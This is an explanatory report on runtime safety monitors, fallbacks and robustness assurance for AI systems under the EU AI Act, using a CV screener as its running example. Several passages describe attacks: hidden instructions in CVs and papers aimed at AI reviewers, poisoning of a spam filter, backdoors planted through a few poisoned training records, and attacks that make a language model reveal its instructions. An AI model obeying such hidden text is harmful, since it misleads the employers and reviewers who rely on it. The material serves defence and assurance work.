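*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a one-tenth-scale model car that a neural network steers using camera images. Every twentieth of a second, a monitor calculated the positions the car could reach in the next second. If any of them overlapped with an obstacle, a simpler controller took over. In simulated races at three speeds, with and without obstacles, the car collided in 41 of 60 one-minute runs with the network alone, and in 12 of 60 with the monitor and backup controller.

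The remaining collisions are unsurprising because nobody had formally verified the backup. When the researchers put the monitor around a different, hand-written controller at the lowest speed, collisions even rose from no runs to every run in one of the two race settings. A provider that adds a safety layer therefore has to test the whole system with and without it.

When the monitor looked further ahead in later experiments, there were no collisions, but the backup drove much more of the time. Allowing for uncertainty also gave the backup more control. With an exact model of the car and an estimated position, the network was in control 77% of the time. When the monitor allowed for errors of 45% in the model's parameters, that fell to 1.6%, so a very cautious monitor can remove almost all the benefit of using the AI.

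### What aviation and functional-safety documents accept

The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, in use since 2014, is a system of this kind, with the pilot as the "advanced controller". It takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot who passed out in a turn in 2016, after the aircraft had dropped more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds.

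ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones, extends the approach to software that nobody can certify by traditional methods. It offers assurance during operation as an alternative to assurance during design. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the level of rigour that a safety assessment requires, but the complex function may be a commercial product whose source code is unavailable. The manufacturer can update the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. A person may serve as the recovery function. Following the standard does not guarantee a regulator's approval, which still depends on the aircraft and its intended use.

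European guidance is more tentative. The *Concept Paper* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA proposed formal specifications for the same two levels in November 2025 and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular parts of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA presents the specifications as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the aviation software maker Daedalean, treats the detection of unfamiliar inputs as part of a neural network's safety assessment.

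Outside aviation, the main reference is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. Simplex belongs to the last group. It also sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can be applied in full, only with additional methods, or not at all. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements.

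A three-part successor, TS 22440, is to contain requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, its scope includes how security threats can affect safety. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* project page. Neither document gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but a provider can use them to argue that its design follows the state of the art, especially if its product controls a machine.

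### Monitors without physical limits

CV screening has no equivalent of a vehicle's stopping distance, so the screener's monitor can't calculate which scores would be beyond recovery. It has to rely on signs that the model may be wrong.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data. A simple method flags an input when the classifier gives even its most likely answer a low probability. Other methods measure how far the model's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training examples. Researchers usually score a detector by the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, where guessing would score 50%.

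Results depend heavily on how unfamiliar the input is. In OpenOOD 1.5, a 2023 benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, the simple method scored about 85% for ImageNet classifiers when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the training data, and about 76% when they were similar. A more elaborate method scored about 96% on very different pictures, but only 78% on similar ones. Unfortunately, faults often produce inputs that look fairly normal, such as half of a two-column CV, which looks much like a short CV.

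Checking for unfamiliar inputs also doesn't reliably catch mistakes, because the screener may score an unusual CV correctly and an ordinary one wrongly. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) shows one way to deal with this. In a demonstration at the aerospace company Collins, a neural network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. The engineers deliberately trained it only on morning images and then ran it in the afternoon. Monitors based on GPS, conventional image processing and motion sensors estimated the aircraft's position and ordered it to slow down or stop when it strayed. The engineers used another monitor, which checked whether the images resembled the training data, to decide when the aircraft could resume normal speed. Protection therefore did not depend on that monitor alone. Cofer also asks whether engineers can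 always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network itself.

For the screener, monitoring batches of CVs may work better than judging each one. Suppose the file reader normally finds no education section in 4% of CVs. In a batch of 200, that is about 8, with a standard deviation of just under 3. If an update raises the share to 10%, the count rises to about 20, which is more than four standard deviations above normal, even though no single CV looks suspicious. Batch monitoring does not help against one applicant's hidden text, and an attacker can search for text that a monitor accepts, as with detectors of adversarial examples.

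### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is high enough and abstains otherwise. C. K. Chow's 1970 rule sets the threshold. If a wrong decision costs €100 and a manual review costs €5, the model should decide only when its confidence is at least 95%. Below that, the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review.

The rule works only if the confidence figures are accurate, so that about 95% of decisions with a confidence of 95% are correct. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed how to use test data to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee on the error rate. Their ImageNet classifier answered almost 60% of cases, and they could be 99.9% sure that its error rate on those was at most 2%, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's five best guesses. The guarantee holds only if new cases come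 from the same source as the test data. A distribution shift, a difference between the data a model receives in use and its training data, breaks that condition and is one of the situations in which a provider most needs a monitor.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) built a system that decides whether to rely on an AI's reading of a mammogram or refer it to clinicians. On past British screening data, it reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers. The system has to learn from many cases with known outcomes, and few employers have such data for the applicants they rejected.

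A model's errors may also fall unevenly across groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found on five datasets that abstaining more often could widen accuracy gaps between groups, and lower accuracy for some, even while average accuracy improved. A provider should therefore check accuracy on the accepted cases separately for each group.

Language models are especially hard to monitor for unfamiliar inputs, because their training data cover so many subjects. A more common approach is to measure whether they know when not to answer. OpenAI published a comparison in September 2025 using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

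| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5 thinking mini, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5 thinking mini did not abstain, more than half of its answers were still wrong. Newer models have more knowledge, so these figures mainly show why a provider needs to measure wrong answers and abstentions separately.

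In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no answer, lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. Extra training in reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, so a model that gets better at solving problems may not get better at recognising when it can't solve one.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reported that this measure rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. This method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as one caused by a missing column in the CV.

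### When most alarms are false

Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 CVs and gets 1% of them wrong. Its monitor catches 90% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct decisions.

| | Wrong decisions | Good decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The monitor misses only 10 errors, or 0.1% of all cases. But recruiters have to review 585 CVs, about 5.9% of the total, and only 15% of the flags are real errors. Good decisions are so much more common than bad ones that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the errors.

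People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained one, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. If recruiters miss 20% of the 90 flagged errors and wrongly reverse 2% of the 495 good decisions, 38 errors remain, compared with 100 without the monitor and 10 if recruiters judged every flagged decision correctly.

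False alarms can also lead people to ignore or disable a monitor. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimated in 2013 that 85% to 99% of clinical alarms needed no action. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". They asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then used the results to make the system wait until the last 1.5 seconds in which recovery was possible.

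The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of an obstruction because a false alarm does little harm. Reviewing a CV unnecessarily takes a few minutes, so many false flags are acceptable in CV screening as long as enough people are available to review them.

A rise in the number of flags can indicate a fault in the screener. If a fault raises the error rate from 1% to 10% and the monitor remains as accurate, flags rise from 585 to 1,350, and two-thirds of them correctly identify errors. The decision rule could then pause the whole screener instead of sending out more individual cases.

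### Safe states when stopping also harms people

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define that state. A machine near a worker can often be made safe by cutting its power, but switching off a system that makes decisions about people can leave them waiting for a job, a loan or money for food.

In hiring, automatic rejection is not a safe state. Holding all CVs does less damage, but the delay can still harm applicants if the employer fills the posts with people scored before the fault. The employer could extend the deadline and make no offers until recruiters have reviewed the held CVs. It would also need to re-examine earlier rejections, since the monitor may have detected the fault late.

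Refusing credit harms an applicant who needs a loan to fix a broken boiler, though a lender may regard it as the cautious choice because it can't lose money on a loan it never makes. During a system fault, a bank could keep existing credit limits in place and have staff assess urgent applications. New loans would still take longer, and the bank would carry some extra risk.

For benefits, the least harmful fallback is usually to keep paying the last verified amount and correct it later. This protects current recipients but not new claimants, who have no earlier amount. Some recipients may also be overpaid and end up owing the authority money. A provisional payment, with a limit on how much the authority can later recover, would reduce both problems at some public expense.

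These examples suggest that the provider and its customer have to agree on the safe state before the system goes into use. The provider knows how the software can fail, but only the employer, bank or authority can decide to extend a deadline or continue a payment.

### Falling back on rules or people

Fixed rules are the closest equivalent of the simple controller in Simplex. An engineer can test every branch of a rule that requires an electrician's licence, and its behaviour won't change over time. Fixed rules may also be nearly as accurate as a complex model. Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial system used in American courts. But a verified rule can still be unfair, and damaged CVs cause errors in both the rule and the model.

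Human reviewers can handle unexpected cases if enough of them are available. At five minutes per CV, reviewing the 585 flagged CVs in the example takes about 49 hours. If the screener stops completely, reviewing all 10,000 takes 833 hours, or almost eight weeks for three recruiters who each spend 35 hours a week on nothing else. An employer that bought the screener to reduce its staff may no longer have three recruiters. A fallback plan should therefore state how many cases people can handle per day and which they take first.

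Handover also takes time. In a driving-simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. At 110 km/h, a car travels almost 800 metres in 25.7 seconds, and an automatic backup must keep it safe until the driver takes over. Recruiters have more time, but they still need the original file, the reason for the flag and a record of what the system has already done.

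An AI's suggestion can sway the person reviewing a case. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. So a recruiter who reviews a flagged CV should probably judge it before seeing the model's score.

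People may also lose skills they rarely use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) report that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI assistant, and in 22.4% of those performed without it after its introduction. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain part of the fall. An employer can guard against a similar decline by having recruiters assess a random sample of CVs without the screener every week. This would also show how often the monitor misses an error.

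## What deployed systems have shown

The real-world use of fallback plans is best documented for driverless cars, because they fail in public and American authorities investigate the serious cases. By contrast, a CV screener could reject suitable people for months without anyone outside the company noticing.

### Fallbacks that failed on the road

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching her label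 between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The employee got no warning during that second. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The software sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

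The car had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. The NTSB still concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without fully replacing it.

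Uber's design left almost nothing except human takeover to prevent the crash, but the operator's phone was streaming a television programme, and the operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's occasional checks of in-car video had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, but investigators found no evidence that it had checked this operator's video.

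On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco pulled over after a crash, a fallback that ran as designed but was wrong for the situation. A human driver had hit a woman and thrown her in front of the taxi, which was run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

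Pulling over usually makes sense after a minor collision, because a car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard. In this crash, the car's system failed in choosing between pulling over and staying put. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash for an investigation that Cruise had commissioned. It found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and made an error about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The system therefore used wrong information to choose a safe state. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to install software that would keep them still after a similar crash, Fortune (2023) reported.

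Staying still can also cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights across the city, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, stopped and blocked streets. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

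If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and a power cut raises requests from 10 a minute to 40, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take another half hour to reach the front.

More staff would not have solved everything, because the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some stalled taxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The rule for dark traffic lights mostly worked, but the human backup failed because many cars needed it at once, a common-cause failure that tests of one car at a time would miss. A screener's provider could have the same problem if a faulty update made hundreds of employers call its support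 staff on the same morning.

### Waymo's safety record

Despite such failures, Waymo's overall record is good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes.

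Together these figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the main uncertainty is whether the figure for human drivers is right. Even if that figure were double the true one, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison over roughly 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This 68% reduction is compatible with the 82% figure, which covers injury crashes and far more miles.

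The IIHS figure is an average, and results varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the good results.

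Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The human data are also incomplete. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, cites an estimate that official American figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. Human drivers look too safe if a comparison ignores these missing cases and too dangerous if it overcorrects for them. A fair comparison also has to match road type and time of day. These problems make the exact percentage doubtful, but they would have to be very large to reverse the result.

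Crash statistics can also miss a dangerous fault. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, one while trying to get around police cars holding back traffic (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Sataua reports, but continued to operate on city streets. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed its crash rate. Detection apparently failed, and a car that doesn't recognise a closed road won't start its fallback in response.

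### How much a good record proves

Suppose every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash, independently of the others. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below some limit, an analyst finds the value at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if no failures occur in n trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at that confidence level, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

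Showing that the cars are safer than people takes even longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a study would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are more common, so detecting the same difference in injuries takes only 161 million miles. Waymo has therefore driven enough to compare injuries. For deaths, even a perfect record over 271 million miles would only just show that the cars match the human rate of 2013. That rate also covers motorcycles and country roads, so it isn't an ideal comparison for city taxis.

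The rule of three also applies to CV screening, but only if someone checks the decisions. If an expert reviews 30,000 of them and finds no error, the error rate is below about one in 10,000. If nobody reviews them and only one wrongly rejected applicant in 20 would discover the mistake and complain, an absence of complaints limits the error rate only to about one in 500. The share who complain may be far lower, because most rejected applicants never learn why they were rejected.

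An update weakens the inference because the old record comes from different software. If a car's software changed 5 million miles ago and nobody has died since, the new version's own record shows only that its death rate is below 60 per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate. Discarding the earlier miles is too strict for an update that changes only the colours on a screen, but if an update affects driving, the provider needs tests or an argument to show why those miles still count. A company that retrains its screener every month may never build up a long record for any one version.

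A system's past record can also leave out the situation in which it later fails. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, that would suggest a death rate below about one in 17,000 trips, but only if later trips were like the earlier ones and the operator was equally attentive. The software's design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and repeating the route could not fix that. Waymo's results vary so much between cities that figures from Phoenix would have poorly predicted those in San Francisco. Similarly, a screening tool that works well for a hospital may do badly for a building firm.

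A good record is even weaker evidence about attacks. The rule of three holds only if future cases arise in the same way as past ones, but an attacker deliberately looks for an input on which the system fails. A screener could score 100,000 CVs without meeting a certain kind of hidden text, then receive hundreds of examples in a week after somebody posts the trick online. The provider needs to attack its own system to learn about this risk, because a longer run without incidents doesn't rule it out.

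### Attacks on AI in use

Real attackers have used several of the methods Article 15(5) names. In 2018 Google's Elie Bursztein reported that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts within a few months to corrupt Gmail's spam filter through data poisoning. They marked huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn from the false labels. This required no knowledge of the model.

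The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei* found hidden instructions in 17 research papers telling AI reviewers to praise them. Both counts leave out hidden text that nobody found, and neither measures how often the text worked.

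Fraudsters have got past face recognition with fake videos and forged documents, rather than the calculated patterns that researchers study. In China, two people used modified phones to feed fake videos into a tax authority's identity check, and issued false invoices worth about $77 million. In California, a man obtained forged driving licences that combined stolen identities with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the same wigs for the identity check. Dozens of his false unemployment claims went through. A more robust face-recognition model would not have stopped him, because the software had correctly matched his face to a forged document.

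Attackers also use public model repositories. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported that about 100 models on Hugging Face, the largest such repository, could run harmful code when someone loaded them. JFrog suspected that researchers had uploaded some of them as experiments. The harmful code was conventional malware in the model file, not a backdoor in the model's behaviour.

Attempts to seed training data are harder to assess. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in 2025 that a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year, and suggested that the articles were aimed at AI systems. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to its test questions. A later study in the *Misinformation Review*, a Harvard journal, found a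 rate of 5% and attributed the repetition to a shortage of reliable sources on some subjects. Chatbots also search the web while answering, so neither result shows that the articles had influenced training.

Researchers produced many other well-known cases. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on the component that decides which of Gmail's malware detectors should examine a file. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file sent it to an unsuitable detector 90% of the time. Google then installed a defence that reduced the attack's success rate to 20%, even with 50 changed bytes. The experiment is strong evidence that a working product had a weakness, but it does not show that criminals had exploited it.

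*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes another demonstration, in which researchers used leaked information to build a copy of Proofpoint's email filter. They designed messages that deceived the copy, and these also got past the original. The paper also includes a leak at the face-recognition company Clearview AI, but this only gave outsiders information they could have used for an attack. Such cases often appear in collections of "real-world" attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed examples mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Some were the work of academics without malicious intent, and others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

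### Do real attackers use gradients?

Laboratory attacks usually calculate a gradient to find the most harmful change to an input. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use much simpler tactics, which is why many companies have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues draw their main evidence from a security company's detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In slides for a 2023 conference, they report that the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in its training data. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the researchers examined 100 possible attacks by hand and found that attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or masking parts of the page and stretching logos.

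Criminals have no economic reason to spend weeks on a mathematical attack if stretching a logo works. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Large services also put several defences in front of their most complex models. In Facebook's spam-detection system, early layers block attacks that depend on many attempts, and few messages reach the deep-learning model at the end.

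However, the phishing sample contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain. It would have missed any page that the detector misclassified with high confidence, which is what a skilled attacker would aim for. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove what real attackers do. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and doesn't add an independent search.

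The distinction may also matter less than it seems. According to the paper on Gmail's malware detection, an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones, without calculating a gradient. Attackers may turn to harder methods once providers have blocked the easy ones. The evidence therefore supports testing simple tricks first, as Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming* recommends, but also testing stronger attacks when a successful one would do serious harm.

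### What incident databases miss

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. An attack appears there only if the victim notices it, recognises that someone has manipulated an AI system, and makes it public or lets a journalist find out. If victims noticed 20% of 1,000 attacks, traced a quarter of those to manipulation of the AI, and disclosed a tenth of the attacks they had traced, the database would contain five. These percentages are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

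Regulators can receive an incomplete account of even a serious crash on a city street. Fortune reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that its car had stopped after hitting a woman. An outside law firm later interviewed 88 employees and contractors and, by Cruise's own summary, found that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive. Staff had played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event to officials but had not told them that the car dragged her.

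Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a screener against a group of applicants could qualify, but a single applicant gaining an interview through hidden text probably would not. The official record may therefore contain few attacks of this kind.

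A provider can estimate how many attacks it misses by planting some itself. Suppose it secretly adds 50 CVs with hidden text to the normal flow, and its staff and software catch 20 of them, or 40%. If they caught 8 real ones in the same period, there were probably about 20, of which they missed about 12. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it holds only for tricks like the planted ones.

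## How firms and assessors check robustness

For most high-risk AI systems, the company that sells the system decides whether it meets Article 15 of the AI Act. The Act calls this check a conformity assessment. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) distinguishes internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system, from assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.

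Internal control applies to seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment. The maker of the CV screener reviews its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it built the screener as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and can start selling. No outsider has to test the screener before it is sold, though an authority may ask for the documents later.

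The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. A provider of these systems may assess itself only if it has followed harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. None exist yet for robustness or cybersecurity, so for now the provider would need a notified body, which is an outside assessor. The maker of the CV screener still assesses itself, but has no official standard to use.

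A notified body examines the provider's documents and can demand more evidence. It must run its own tests if it finds the provider's unsatisfactory. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the law covering that product, which usually also involves an outside body.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the duties for the CV screener begin. A high-risk system that falls under both laws normally follows the AI Act's procedure for both. Products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, such as identity-management software, are an exception. If the AI Act would let their providers assess themselves, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure still applies to cybersecurity. A CV screener is unlikely to be in those classes, so its provider would probably assess the screener's cybersecurity itself, too.

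A substantial modification requires a new assessment. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) gives replacing the underlying language model as a possible example. A provider that rents its model from another company may therefore have to repeat the assessment whenever the supplier changes the model.

### What firms report about their defences

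Self-assessment works only if providers know their own weaknesses. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Staff at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems, and data poisoning was the attack that worried them most. The 28 were not a random sample, but companies have little reason to invent such a weakness. If the sample had been random, the true share without the right tools would probably lie between 72% and 98%.

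Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners in 2023 and found that organisations had more defences if they had faced threats or expected to become a target. People who knew more about machine learning security also perceived the threats differently, so a company that knows little about these attacks may see no reason to defend against them. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners the same year, and many said that they could not assess their own risk and that their employers rewarded other work.

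Later surveys cover more companies but are less specific about robustness. In a 2024 Deloitte survey of 500 managers in Germany, almost half said their companies had not yet seriously started work on the AI Act, while more than a third felt well prepared. IBM's 2025 report on data breaches covered 600 organisations that had suffered one. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. Another 8% did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI. Access controls can keep intruders away from training data, but they don't stop an applicant from submitting a CV with hidden text.

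These surveys show what companies worry about and which measures they say they have, but not whether the measures work. A company with a detector for adversarial examples would truthfully report having a defence, even if an attacker who knew about the detector could quickly get past it. Researchers who measured their own defences have also been badly wrong about them, so a survey answer is even weaker evidence that a defence works. Talluri's review of nine sources on robustness testing found no field studies of attacks on systems in use and no studies of how practitioners interpret robustness reports.

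### An assurance case for the CV screener

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Safety engineers write them for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. The AI Act doesn't require an assurance case, but a provider could use one to organise the evidence in its technical documentation.

Suppose the main claim is that the CV screener is robust enough to rank applicants for office jobs at employers who follow its instructions. The provider divides this into five smaller claims and collects evidence for each. The results in the table are invented.

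| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader passes on the whole CV | The test files have the layouts that applicants use | It extracted 98% of the words in 3,000 CVs | Which words it lost |
| The model judges CVs well | Careful recruiters are a fair standard of comparison | It agreed with two recruiters on 95% of 2,000 intact CVs | The recruiters and the model may share a prejudice |
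| Hidden text rarely helps an applicant | Most applicants are less skilled than the testers | In two weeks, testers who knew the design got 3 of 500 unsuitable CVs through | Someone may find a better trick and publish it |
| The training records are genuine | Each record leads back to a real employer | Employers confirmed all 300 records in a random sample | Up to 1% of the records could still be false |
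| People take over when the screener fails | The monitor stops the scoring and recruiters read the queue | In a drill, the monitor noticed within an hour that the file reader was off | It may miss smaller faults, and some customers have no spare recruiters |

The doubt about the training records is more serious than it looks, because 1% of 100,000 records is 1,000, and some of the fine-tuning experiments needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. The provider would need stronger evidence, such as proof of a limit on how many records any one supplier can contribute.

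Doubts also add up. If the provider is 95% sure of each of the five claims, the probability that all five are true could be as low as 75%. If the claims are independent, it is 77%.

Even if all five claims are true, the main claim may be false. The file reader lost 2% of the words, which would hardly matter if it lost a few from every CV. But the same 2% could be half the text of the 4% of CVs that have two columns. Suppose the model is right about only 60% of the applicants with those CVs. The screener is then right 93.6% of the time overall (0.96 × 95% + 0.04 × 60%), close to the 95% in the model's own test, but it is wrong about 40% of applicants with two-column CVs.

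Each component passed a genuine test, but the provider tested the model on intact CVs rather than on the file reader's output. The drill doesn't cover this, because a switched-off reader is much easier to notice than a missing column. The case needs a sixth claim, that the model performs well on CVs the reader has processed. The provider can test this by running the 2,000 original files through the whole screener and reporting the results for each layout.

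Engineers often draw such cases as diagrams, using a method called Goal Structuring Notation. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) includes part of such a diagram for Article 15(5). It covers attacks that use unusual combinations of characters to make a language model reveal its instructions or swear. The provider first filters out suspicious characters, then adjusts the filter as it tests more combinations, and retrains the model if filtering isn't enough.

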